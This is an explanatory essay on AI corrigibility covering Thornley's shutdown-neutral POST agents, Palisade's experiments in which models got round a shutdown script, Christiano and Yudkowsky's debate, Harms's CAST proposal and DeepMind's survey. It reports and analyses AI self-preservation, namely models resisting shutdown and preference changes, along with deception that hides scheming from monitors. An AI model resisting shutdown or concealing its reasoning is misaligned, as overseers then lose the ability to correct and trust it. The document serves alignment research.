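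Thorstad describes a theorem by Thornley that explains why agents with ordinary preferences tend to interfere with their shutdown buttons. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Only an exactly indifferent agent does neither, and the slightest change in what it expects would end its indifference.

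*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A coffee robot of this kind prefers ten cups by noon to five by noon. It has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at six, however many cups it would have made by six. This lack of preference differs from indifference in that a small bonus doesn't remove it. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a penny, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music won't choose law just because it pays a penny more.

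Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each running time is. An example prompt from the latest experiments shows what this means. An AI has to summarise a legal case and will probably shut down early:

| Option | Chance of early and late shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
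| Do nothing | 65% and 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.10 |
| Write a script that makes late shutdown likelier | 25% and 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

An ordinary agent writes the script because 5.50 is more than 5.10. Thornley's agent compares 3 with 1 and 9 with 7, finds that the script makes the summary worse in both cases, and doesn't write it. It ignores the chances of each case, so it can't gain by changing them. The proof covers interference that has some downside for the agent, and disabling a switch usually takes at least a little time.

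This agent violates completeness, one of the assumptions behind the coherence theorems, so a dealer might try to exploit it. Suppose it starts with good coffee and a noon shutdown. It has no preference between that and a six o'clock shutdown, so it may swap one for the other, then swap again for bad coffee and a noon shutdown, which it likes less than what it started with. It can avoid this loss by following a plan that never ends in an outcome worse than one it gave up. Decision theorists call this policy resolute choice.

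One commenter on MIRI's restatement noted that such an agent therefore needs a decision rule as well as preferences, and that only some rules leave it willing to shut down. Another expected that any AI able to invent important technology would be pushed to rewrite itself until nobody could exploit it, whether or not its makers wanted that. The reply was that developers can probably train an AI not to complete its preferences, though this may take some cleverness. The formula sought in item 23 was meant to be "coherent", and Thornley's proposal works only if an agent can be very capable without being fully coherent.

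Thornley and his collaborators have begun to test whether training can produce such agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, they trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The method puts an agent in the same situation many times in a row and reduces its reward when it keeps choosing the same running time. The agent earns the most by varying how long it runs and collecting as much as it can in each case. Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, extended the method to larger agents and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026).

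On 7 October 2026 the group announced that some of its earlier results for language models were partly due to the order of the options in the prompts. The updated summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new experiments on four models, with the options in random order. The prompts let the model choose when to shut down and how good its work should be. The table gives the models' neutrality on new kinds of task, where 0 means a model always picks the same running time and 1 means it picks the two running times equally often.

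| Model | No extra training | Conventional reward | POST training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

A 70/30 split would score 0.88. The trained models still almost always picked the better piece of work for the running time they chose. The group then gave them prompts like the legal one, which differ from anything in the training. The share of answers in which the model paid to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for conventionally trained models, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence, which seems right, because these are small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and nobody has shown that the trait would survive in a system that acts for weeks.

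Thorstad objects to what the agent gives up. In one of his examples, the agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button that gives it three more. A neutral agent presses it half the time, even if the extra steps would bring a thousand times as many coins. In the legal example, refusing the script lowers the expected score by only 0.40. If the late summary were worth 90 instead of 9 (and 88 with the script), refusing would cut the expected score from about 66 to about 33, and the agent would still refuse. Cullen and colleagues accept this loss because an agent that prefers the longer run is liable to resist shutdown.

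Thorstad thinks we may not need to accept POST's drawbacks. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that hears an urgent request to stop learns that its plan may be disastrous, and an AI that respects people will count defying the request against the plan. He grants that AI will not always do what we want, but thinks that is far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may be so, but the shutdown problem concerns AIs that lack this respect. POST is meant to protect against such AIs, and whether it is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely they are.

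Thornley's agent is neutral in both directions, so it won't give up even 0.001 of a cup to repair a worn relay, since the repair would make an early stop more likely. Thornley also acknowledges that it is hard to ensure that such agents always prefer to build helpers that people can shut down. He answers first that an agent that trains a helper faces an alignment problem of its own, and developers can watch for that more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. Second, a neutral agent won't give up anything to keep the training secret, so people will probably notice it.

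### Whether resistance appears with intelligence

The best-known evidence on item 23's last claim comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. This looks like the behaviour Yudkowsky had warned about.

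But when the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, though only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its figure to 2%. Two researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models once the prompt explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that people should word shutdown requests carefully, and that one study of one harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes.

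A Palisade employee commented on MIRI's restatement, objecting that confusion about instructions doesn't fully explain the resistance. Some models still resisted shutdown after very explicit instructions, and resistance became more common when those instructions were moved from the user's message to the developer's, which should carry more authority. Harder maths problems made almost no difference.

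None of this separates the effect of ability from that of training. A critic in the same comments cited a study that comes closer to doing so, a follow-up to the experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. By the critic's account, the study found that equally capable models can differ greatly in this behaviour, so ability alone doesn't produce it, at least at that level.

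MIRI's restatement warns against trusting any such test. If a colleague called Bob behaved well while playing dictator of a small town, that would reveal little about whether he would be a safe dictator with an army, because he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory has no real chance to defeat its makers, and any prediction of what it will do when it has one depends on an untested theory of how its mind will change. The argument is sound, but it weakens the evidence on both sides, since a model may also resist in a test because the scene looks like fiction.

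Max Harms, who wants deference to be an AI's only objective, agreed in the comments that goals like staying switched on conflict with corrigibility. But he had seen arguments that a nearly corrigible AI will become more corrigible, and he didn't understand why Yudkowsky and Soares were sure which effect would be stronger. He thought people would have to find out by experiment, but would much rather nobody built superintelligence for now.

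Another commenter tried to estimate how fast corrigibility declines with intelligence. Based on five years of language models, he thought the decline was slow. He supposed that each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can do requires twice as much corrigibility training and 1.5 times as much training overall. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of the effort would be about 18 times larger, which he thought companies could manage because they now put so little effort into it. These figures were guesses, and he put the chance that corrigibility will become much worse by the time AI can multiply the economy tenfold at 15% or more.

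## Christiano on whether corrigibility has a simple core

Paul Christiano originated the argument that a nearly corrigible AI will become more corrigible, and he and Yudkowsky were disputing the ideas behind it years before "AGI Ruin". Both suspected that corrigibility might have a core, a simple principle from which all the corrigible behaviours would follow. Arbital's entry on corrigibility describes an AI that understands that its design may be flawed, and so lets its programmers correct it even when the correction doesn't look right to it. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether training could give an AI such a principle.

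### Believing that 51 is prime

In 2018 a researcher compiled an FAQ about Christiano's research plan, and Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. In the plan, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, each working on a small part. Developers then train a new assistant to do alone what the whole team did, and repeat the process with the new assistant. The plan requires the assistants to stay corrigible as they get smarter.

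Yudkowsky replied in a long comment under the list. He thought corrigibility probably has a core simpler than all of human values, in the sense that a shorter program could express it. But he expected that core to be very hard to find by training on human-labelled examples, because deference is "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". Someone quoted the comment in a November 2021 discussion as his explanation of why he thought corrigibility unnatural.

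His example, an earlier version of 222 + 222 = 555, was a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). He thought that such a mind is possible and that a fairly simple design for it exists. It would act on the belief even when this put it at a disadvantage, and it would never learn to work around the mistake, but it would otherwise keep learning and improving itself. He thought developers would be very unlikely to get such a mind by training a system on the answers people would expect if 51 were prime. So a principle can be simple to state and still be very unlikely to result from training.

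Yudkowsky had already drawn the distinction he would use in item 24 of "AGI Ruin". He argued that nothing pushes an AI away from most goals, but that almost any way of thinking, worked out in detail, leads away from deference.

Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would argue from a human case, as Kokotajlo and his co-author later did, that a person who wanted to be corrigible towards an alien could manage it. Yudkowsky doubted that this wish would survive great intelligence. A woman whose parents taught her to obey baby-eating aliens might keep deferring to them, but he didn't think she would if she understood them exactly and could rewrite her own mind. He compared her to someone brought up in a strict faith whose beliefs would collapse if their intelligence kept rising.

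A later commenter objected that such a faith collapses because it rests on a factual claim that turns out to be wrong. Wanting to leave other people the resources and freedom to run their own lives doesn't rest on such a claim, so it's not obvious how learning more would change it. This is a good objection to the comparisons with faith and with 51, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's other claim, that training would have trouble producing the wish.

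### The basin

Christiano's case for optimism in his 2017 post starts with the successors an imperfect AI would build. An AI that has learned a slightly wrong version of its operators' wishes will normally pass the error on, because it prefers successors that share its own goals. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share its operators' goals, including those it doesn't yet understand. Even a corrigible AI with only a rough idea of what people want can tell that they would want that idea to become more accurate.

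Suppose the first generation of an AI is wrong about 10% of its operators' preferences. If each later generation corrects half the errors it inherits, the sixth is wrong about 0.3% of the preferences. If each instead copies the errors and adds two percentage points of its own, the sixth is wrong about 20%. Christiano described the corrigible case as a broad basin of attraction. Developers would only need to start somewhere in the basin, without getting human values exactly right, because later generations would correct the errors.

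Christiano thought there were about even odds that researchers could state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance, but he did not think his plan needed one. He thought an AI could learn corrigibility, along with other useful habits, from people who supervised the steps of its reasoning.

Yudkowsky doubted both the landing and the later steps. He argued that gradient descent produces systems that mostly do what their trainers wanted but have "squiggles", unusual inputs on which they do something else. Image classifiers already had them, and could be completely fooled by pictures that look ordinary to a person. He also thought the first assistant would already have to be dangerously clever, because a person of average intelligence could not build a safe and much more intelligent person even in a thousand years.

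Christiano answered that he was not relying on an AI trained to be corrigible in one situation to remain so in a new one. Developers would go on training it on whatever odd situations came up. Some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards, such as an AI dismantling the means of correction, so for these he hoped to train in a wide safety margin. He wanted to know how much larger a network would have to be in order to do its job and also behave corrigibly on every input. (He later said that he had been too strong when he wrote that he didn't care about the other question, because many other approaches do depend on it.)

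"AGI Ruin" predicts in items 21 and 22 that good behaviour will fail to carry over to new situations. Christiano's plan requires it to carry over only a short way at a time, but also requires people, or AIs they can trust, to keep judging the system's behaviour correctly as it gets smarter.

A commenter on Christiano's argument suspected that there is also a broad basin of AIs that only seem corrigible, spending 99% of their thinking on behaving well and 1% on working out when they could safely stop. Christiano agreed that an AI waiting to betray its makers is not in the basin he meant. That basin protects against gradual drift away from corrigibility, but developers would need other methods to guard against sudden betrayal. He suggested trying to provoke bad behaviour during training, proving mathematical limits on what a network will do, and looking inside the network for signs of scheming.

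Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment has a solution that keeps working as AI grows. He read Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that it doesn't.

### Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022, two weeks after Yudkowsky's list appeared, Christiano published his response, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The agreements come first, and several are close to Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting that trained deference will last:

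- Powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from people.
- People have to get alignment right on the first critical try.
- Training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want the reward. Past some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all behave well in training, because a good score protects their influence.
- An AI will learn how the world works more reliably than it will learn a habit such as trying to help people. Even if its training data show somebody being nice, it's more likely in the end to learn the physical process that produced the data.
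- Nobody has a plan for aligning AI that is very likely to work without many changes.

He warned that he was stating his disagreements mostly without argument. These bear most closely on items 21 to 24:

- **Whether good behaviour carries over.** Many of Yudkowsky's points are roughly right, but he reasons too loosely to chain several of them together. Foreseeable methods don't require a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training as the AI gradually improves.
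- **Evolution.** Natural selection is a weak comparison, because people can deliberately shape training. Animal breeding is a better one.
- **Consequentialist reasoning.** Yudkowsky's thinking about its "deep nature" is too sloppy to reach correct conclusions, and the claims he bases on it are "wildly overconfident".
- **The missing formula.** MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility is "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. Society has put very little effort into the problem, and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.
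- **Learning before the critical try.** People can study failures in weaker systems and learn a lot from them. Nothing forces developers to do this before they build AGI, and Christiano thought that made the institutional problem much worse but the scientific one only somewhat worse.
- **Pivotal acts.** No single act has to save the world. Aligned AIs can reduce the danger bit by bit, by speeding up alignment research, for example, or by producing convincing evidence of the risk.

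Christiano does not answer item 23 directly. He rejects the inference from MIRI's failure and dismisses the reasoning about consequentialism in a sentence, but he never says why an AI with almost any goal would not share the coffee robot's reason to guard its off switch. He also does not discuss item 24's distinction between an AI that wants what people want and one that accepts correction. He comes closest to an answer in the 2017 post, where the AI's concern for its operators is supposed to extend to their wish to be able to switch it off.

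Christiano's breeding example takes up a point from the 2018 dispute. He wrote that breeding humans for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely produce people who were corrigible and friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully in each generation, he thought, it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. Yudkowsky's woman with the baby-eating aliens also stops deferring only once she is much more intelligent than anyone alive. So both expect deference to fail eventually, but they disagree about how much people could do with AI before then. The comparison favours Christiano only as long as the breeders can tell friendly people from people who act friendly while they are being selected, and an AI's trainers have the same problem.

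Other disagreements affect how much time people would have. Christiano expected AIs to become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous, and thought that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. One later reviewer traced most of the two men's dispute to disagreements about how suddenly AI will improve, how promising current training methods are, and what kind of debate is worth having.

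### A list written in an afternoon

A highly rated comment on "AGI Ruin" said that many people could have written such a list. Readers asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged anyone to do it. He said he didn't believe in such tests, but later that June he set one anyway. He was serialising a novel online in which a civilisation more careful than ours keeps principles ready for building a limited AI in an emergency. He asked readers to write down principles for an AI that could do one task, or one kind of task, "and not destroy the world by doing it". They had about a day before he published his own, which he wrote in an afternoon.

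The table sets five of his principles beside related ideas that readers submitted.

| Yudkowsky's principle | What the AI does | A related idea from a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Changes nothing that an ordinary way of doing the task would leave alone | Prefer actions that people can undo |
| Mild optimisation | Stops searching once it has an adequate solution | Charge the AI a little utility for every step of computation |
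| Abortability | Builds an off switch into every plan it makes | Have small, fast outside systems watch for unusual behaviour |
| Behaviourism | Does not model other minds at all | Make sure that an AI trained to prove theorems can't also learn to model people |
| Domaining | Learns only what its task requires | Ask for a program that solves a more general problem, and withhold the details of your own case |

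Several of these principles are easier to name than to implement. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI told to minimize its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, since a living patient would keep affecting the world. A reader imagined an AI that ignores repeated requests to put a strawberry on a plate, predicting that its exasperated owner will do it herself, and counts the task as done when she does.

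Others doubted that asking for such a list was the right approach. One participant was not sure what Yudkowsky meant by corrigibility, or whether it was a single idea or just a collection of unrelated properties that make a powerful AI less likely to kill everyone on the first failure. The same person distinguished principles that guide the designers from goals that the finished system pursues, and warned that some of those principles would be dangerous if an AI tried to maximise them. Another writer thought one set of suggestions deserved more readers and expanded it into a post, *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*.

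The last item on Yudkowsky's list is the simple core. This is the possibility of building an AI that understands corrigibility as a compact general idea and would work out for itself the principles its makers had forgotten. He advised against trying this in a hurry, because the idea is much harder to pin down than anything else on the list. His position had changed little since 2018. He thought the core might exist, but preferred a number of separate safeguards that people could check one by one.

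### The broken vase

Christiano declined the exercise in the highest-rated reply. He didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of behaviours such as "shuts down when asked". He thought it more useful to ask what kind of system produces such behaviours, and whether there is a real dividing line between those systems and the rest.

Christiano's main example was a cleaner who accidentally breaks a valuable vase. Suppose the owner rates the cleaner's work out of ten. The ratings below are invented, but they follow the order he described.

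| What the cleaner does | Rating if she knew everything | Rating she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her about the vase | 8 | 8 |
| Clears up and says nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Makes a weak attempt to hide it, and denies it when asked | 2 | 2 |
| Buys a near-identical vase and keeps up an elaborate lie | 0 | 10 |

Only the behaviours at the two ends get high ratings. Christiano called the honest end corrigible and the other incorrigible. He said the distinction is "crisp" because the behaviours in between do badly. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on exactly where anyone draws the line.

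He found the same pattern when an AI is asked to shut down. An AI that turns itself off and tidies up gets a high mark. It gets a lower mark if it turns itself off but leaves other programs running, and a still lower one if it tries and fails to stop its owner from marking it down. But an AI that overpowers its owner can't get a low mark. The pattern also appears when developers use tools to read an AI's thoughts, since an AI that hides its scheming badly looks worse than one that hides it perfectly or has nothing to hide.

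In Christiano's account, the gap arises because people have a rough sense of what it means to be informed and in control, and because they try to correct any slight loss of either when they notice it. Their sense needn't be exact, because this reaction does most to separate the two groups. He concluded that a system that already predicts well what people would rate highly should need little further training to tell the groups apart.

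This is a better argument for a natural boundary than anything in the earlier exchanges, but it gives no method for keeping an AI on the right side. A cleaner who changes her habits gradually, keeping the changes that raise her rating, will stay honest because the first small lie lowers it, whereas one who considers every possible plan before choosing will pick the elaborate lie. Christiano said that researchers sometimes hope training will work like the first process, but that he did not think this hope works robustly. He also said that nobody could yet define the space of behaviours so that the two groups are separate in it, and that doing so would probably solve the problem.

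One commenter thought the two groups of behaviour looked separate along a single line but might connect once a plan could vary in thousands of ways. Harms, who works at MIRI, later described a homeowner who doesn't want to hear about vases. She would like the cleaner to replace the vase without mentioning it, and would least like the cleaner to replace it and subtly manipulate her into thinking well of the work. Harms saw no obvious boundary between these two cases, since each involves a new vase and an owner who doesn't know about it. Christiano had noted that people may prefer not to be told about such things, but he thought this would not change which group a behaviour belongs to.

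Christiano also predicted that judging the lists would come down to taste. After Yudkowsky published his, one reader roughly estimated that most of the difference between it and the best submissions was indeed a matter of taste, and that it was less clearly fundamental than "AGI Ruin". The exercise therefore gave little evidence for Yudkowsky's view that others could not have written such a list, and little evidence about whether corrigibility has a core.

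### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms took the idea of a core further than either of them. In June 2024 he began a series of posts on "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST) with an overview, *0. CAST*. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) is a shorter version for AI researchers. It proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people, their "principals", to guide, correct and control them. Honesty, a working off switch and corrigible successors would then follow from that one aim, as the core was supposed to ensure.

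Harms took from Christiano the belief that corrigibility is a simple idea that training could teach, and that an AI close to it would help its makers bring it closer. But he rejected Christiano's expectation that corrigibility will emerge by itself in an AI that tries to satisfy its operators' wishes. Someone who asks a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee, and at that moment cares only a little whether the robot is corrigible. A robot that adds up her wishes can sacrifice her weak wish for corrigibility to satisfy stronger ones. If it could cure cancer by ignoring her, it would, since she would rather have the cure.

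Harms agrees with Yudkowsky here. He expects any second goal, such as the paperclip goal in Byrnes's design, to gradually weaken an AI's deference, because deference conflicts with behavior that is useful for almost every goal.

But he denies that deference's conflict with useful behaviour makes it hard to train. Driving in circles wastes fuel and serves almost no goal, yet it's easy to train a vehicle to do it. And like the actor whose script calls for "555", an AI can say that 51 is prime without believing it. He also disputes Yudkowsky's suggestion that corrigibility doesn't reduce to a utility function. An agent would be corrigible if it maximised a measure, from 0 to 1, of how corrigible it had been to its principal over a whole history. Nobody can write down such a measure. Nobody can write down a measure of a poem's beauty either, but Harms thinks people can still train an AI to write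 beautiful poems.

The circling vehicle shows that training can produce behaviour that hardly any other goal would lead to. It is less useful as a guide to training errors, because a vehicle that drives in slightly lopsided circles does no harm. Yudkowsky argued in item 24 that an AI trained to defer, but which learns something slightly different, again has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Harms's reply depends on the basin of attraction, the idea that a slightly flawed corrigible AI should notice its flaws and let people fix them.

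One reviewer thought Harms had clarified the idea enough to turn corrigibility into an engineering problem. Another was not persuaded, and pointed out that Harms himself agrees that corrigibility is anti-natural.

### The flaws Harms found

In 2025 Harms published a list of flaws in his own proposal. The worst was in a formula for the power that an AI leaves in a person's hands, which he had hoped would capture something like corrigibility. In a simplified form, the AI should maximise the average of

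V_O(f(W, O)) − V_O(f(W, W))

W is what the person wants and O is what her request expresses. W and O are independent random draws from the same set of possible wishes. f(W, O) is the outcome the AI brings about when she wants W and asks for O, and V_O scores an outcome by the standards of someone who wants O. The first term rewards the AI for giving her what she asks for. Harms subtracted the second term so that the score would be zero for a powerless person, whose requests make no difference.

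Suppose a person wants either coffee or tea, with equal probability. The right drink scores 1, the wrong one 0, and a wrecked kitchen −10 whichever drink she wants. An obedient AI always serves what she asks for. When her request matches her wish, the two terms cancel. When she wants coffee but asks for tea, both terms score drinks as a tea drinker would. The first is 1 because she gets tea, and the second is 0 because she would have got coffee if she had asked for it. Her request differs from her wish half the time, so the average difference between the terms is 0.5.

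A second AI serves the drink only when the request doesn't match the wish, and wrecks the kitchen when it does. Matching cases still cancel to zero, so wrecking the kitchen doesn't lower its score there. In the other cases it scores 1 − (−10) = 11, and its average is 5.5. The second AI therefore scores higher than the first. Real people nearly always ask for what they want, so the second AI would nearly always wreck the kitchen.

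Harms had expected the formula to make an AI obedient even if it knew everything about the person. He now thinks an AI maximising it would make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as it could into whatever most possible people would hate. Dropping the subtracted term removes the reward for doing this, but when a request is ambiguous, the AI may then gather power because power would help fulfil most wishes. Harms decided to keep the formula only as a warning. Few people had checked it, and as far as he knew no other MIRI researcher had examined it seriously. He had warned readers about his mathematics from the start.

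His other corrections weaken the part he took from Christiano. An AI might be nearly corrigible, in that it rarely goes wrong, and yet no small change to its network would make it fully corrigible. The two systems would behave alike, but their networks may be very different, and developers have to get from one to the other by changing the network. They might have to start again with a different design. He now thinks the image of a ball rolling downhill made steady improvement look easier than it is likely to be.

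Developers may also run out of visible faults to correct long before the AI is safe. Harms compared them to a mechanic whose engine makes a grinding noise. The mechanic swaps parts until the noise stops, but can only find out whether the fault is gone by driving the car. With AGI, the equivalent test could be catastrophic. A mechanic with a good theory of engines would know what else to check, such as the exhaust. Harms expects that developers without a comparable theory of minds will end up with something that looks safer and safer without being safe. On this point he has moved towards Yudkowsky's view.

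He still thinks his proposal is basically right, because people might recover from a near miss at corrigibility but might not recover from one at human values. In his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially nobody had tested the idea. There were no benchmarks or training runs for it, and he asked anyone who wanted to try one to get in touch.

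## The DeepMind alignment team's views on items 23 and 24

Most people who replied to "AGI Ruin" chose which items to discuss, but eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI company, rated how far they agreed with each one. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind research scientist who posts as Vika, ran the survey and published it on LessWrong on 12 August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. That November she collected it with the team's other posts on what could go wrong with AI in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022).

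The eight respondents gave their own opinions, not DeepMind's or those of its other safety researchers. Their comments are unsigned, so the survey doesn't show whether Rohin Shah, who led the team by the following March, wrote any of them.

### How to read the ratings

Respondents could agree, mostly agree, mostly disagree, disagree, or call an item unclear. Krakovna gave each item a row in a table and sorted its ratings from agreement to disagreement, so a column doesn't show one person's answers. For example, if four people agreed and four disagreed with each of items 23 and 24, the two rows would look identical whether the same four people agreed with both items or everyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other.

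This makes it hard to count the people who think corrigibility is anti-natural but still achievable. A reader can only work out a minimum. If seven of the eight participants accepted item 23 and six rejected item 24, at least five must have done both.

Krakovna also wrote a short summary of each item, usually from Yudkowsky's own bolded words. All the respondents had read the full list at some point, but some rated the summaries and others the originals. This matters for item 23, because its summary includes only the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning. Respondents who rated that summary gave no opinion on MIRI's failed search for a formula or on the warning that new reasons to resist correction may appear at high intelligence.

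The table shows where the survey's overview places four items, and the ratings that accompany the comments on them.

| Item | Claim, in brief | Place in the overview | Ratings given with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Capabilities generalise further than alignment | Among the most controversial | Agree; mostly agree |
| 22 | Intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not | Among the most controversial | Mostly agree; unclear |
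| 23 | Corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning | Among the most agreed | Agree; mostly agree; mostly agree |
| 24 | A Sovereign and a corrigible AI are different routes, both unsolvable, and people blur them | Among the most disputed | Unclear; mostly disagree; mostly disagree |

The comments are a poor guide to how the whole group voted. Both people who commented on item 21 accepted it, yet it was among the items that divided the team most, so those who doubted it must not have given their reasons in the comments.

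### What the respondents wrote

All three respondents who commented on item 23 accepted the conflict but limited what follows from it. One agreed outright, but took Yudkowsky to believe that everything tends towards *pure* consequentialism, and disagreed with that. Another mostly agreed, but thought developers could avoid building "arbitrarily consequentialist systems", presumably meaning systems that choose actions only by their outcomes. The third mostly agreed but called the item misleading, and endorsed Christiano's reply to the exercise Yudkowsky set in June. In that reply, about the cleaner and the broken vase, Christiano argued that there is a real dividing line between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour.

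So a high level of agreement with item 23 doesn't mean the team shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about it. Throughout the survey, Krakovna and her colleagues found that people often accepted an item as stated but disagreed about how much it adds to the danger. As a result, many settled on "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team wrote that it should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications. With only one score, someone who is certain of the conflict but thinks it is easy to avoid could give the same rating as someone who thinks the conflict is only probable but would be fatal.

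Item 24 has the opposite problem, because it combines several claims and a respondent can reject it without being hopeful about corrigibility. All three commenters agreed that the two routes should be kept apart. None of them knew whom Yudkowsky had in mind or thought that researchers were confusing the two very much. Only two also objected to the claim that the routes are hopeless. The low rating therefore partly reflects their view of how other researchers argue. The team's overview gives both objections, and adds that the team was working on corrigible systems rather than Sovereigns and that the difficulties "could be surmountable", especially if developers can avoid arbitrarily consequentialist systems.

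The comments on item 22 also bear on corrigibility. One respondent mostly agreed that alignment has no simple core, but thought that "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple core. This is closer to deference than to human values, since an AI could try to help someone without already knowing everything they care about. In 2018, Yudkowsky had allowed that corrigibility might have a short description, but he doubted whether training would find it. The other respondent thought there might be a system for which alignment is an attractor, a state it tends to return to, which resembles Christiano's basin.

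On item 21, one respondent expected capabilities to generalise further than alignment by default, but took hope from the fact that people can overcome this problem. Yet people are also Yudkowsky's main example of alignment failing to generalise, since they abandoned the target that natural selection had trained them on. Both can be right if the respondent meant that people manage to apply their own values in new circumstances. But that would be little comfort if training had given an AI the wrong values.

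Some of the doubt about items 21 and 22 probably came from uncertainty about what a "sharp left turn" is. Krakovna said in an interview that members of the team had understood Soares's scenario differently, so she wrote a version that separated it into three claims: the AI's abilities rise suddenly, the methods that kept it aligned stop working, and people can't step in to prevent the result. One respondent mostly disagreed with item 12, which says that high intelligence is a drastic change of conditions, because it relied on a sharp left turn, which the respondent thought unlikely. Another asked, under item 10, why anyone would count on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous situations when developers could train for what they want there. Christiano had given Yudkowsky much the same answer.

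Corrigibility came up again under item 34, which says that people can't take part in deals that superintelligences make with one another. One respondent was not convinced that this is an unusually hard case of corrigibility for the AI that people would use to help them. The reasoning seems to be that an AI that defers to its operators would also defer to them about whom it makes deals with. If so, item 34 adds no new obstacle, but people would still have to build an AI that defers to them.

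### Anti-natural and still solvable

In March 2023 the team published slides from a talk about its strategy. The slides list the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural (item 23) among the team's agreements with Yudkowsky, and the claim that it is unsolvable (item 24) among the disagreements. The team noted that these lists describe the thinking behind its plan and differ a little from the opinions of the average survey respondent.

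The two positions are consistent because item 23 describes a pressure, whose effect depends on what else acts on the system. Byrnes's version of the coffee robot would always get more coffee by disabling its switch, but it leaves the switch alone as long as control makes up more than about 8.3% of its total score.

The slides give a reason why real systems might resemble this robot. The team expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing models, trained further on people's ratings of their answers. It expected such a system to pursue goals coherently in new situations, though not necessarily in every situation, and did not assume that the system would come to maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that all minds that get good at hard tasks develop towards maximising expected utility. The survey includes this claim among its cruxes, worded as whether consequentialism is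 "a powerful attractor".

Suppose each round of training on results cuts the share of the control score by a quarter, because the robot delivers more coffee when it cares less about control. Over three rounds the share falls from 20% to 15%, then to about 11% and 8.4%, while the robot behaves perfectly and its trainers see nothing wrong. In the fourth round the share falls to 6.3%, and the robot disables its switch. The conflict stays harmless if training does not reduce the share, or if the trainers can measure it and restore it.

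In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people were not on course to solve these problems in time, not that the problems were unsolvable in principle. The team's statement that corrigibility can be solved therefore contradicts him only if it means solved soon and without a fatal first mistake. The statement doesn't include a timeframe, and the survey's wording is cautious.

The team did disagree with Yudkowsky about how strong the first corrigible systems have to be. Item 6, that somebody must carry out a pivotal act, was among the most disputed in the survey. The respondents accepted that the period of acute danger has to end, but didn't think that one small group had to end it with a single drastic action. One suggested that people could end it by cooperating, or with help from narrow AI, without any system having dangerous capabilities. Under that plan, an AI would need to stay corrigible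 only at a level of capability where the team thought this achievable. Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that such measures were either politically impossible or too weak. The survey contains opinions on this but no new evidence.

### The work this leaves

If corrigibility can survive only in systems that aren't too consequentialist, somebody has to find out how to build those and keep them useful. The team proposed three ways to limit unaligned consequentialism:

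- **Process-based feedback.** Trainers reward an AI for steps that look sound to them, and not for the result. A coffee robot rewarded for cups delivered will learn to send the person at the switch to an early lunch if that brings in more coffee. A robot rewarded on its plan gains nothing from the lunch unless a supervisor approves of it. The protection is only as good as the supervisor's judgement, since the plan may look like a kindness.
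- **Limited situational awareness.** Developers try to keep an AI from understanding that it is a program in training with people watching it. An AI that doesn't know about its switch can't plan around it. This would be hard to keep up in an AI that does alignment research, which would have to know a great deal about how people train and stop AIs.
- **Limited domains.** Developers train an AI only on the kind of task they need, as in the "domaining" principle on Yudkowsky's own list.

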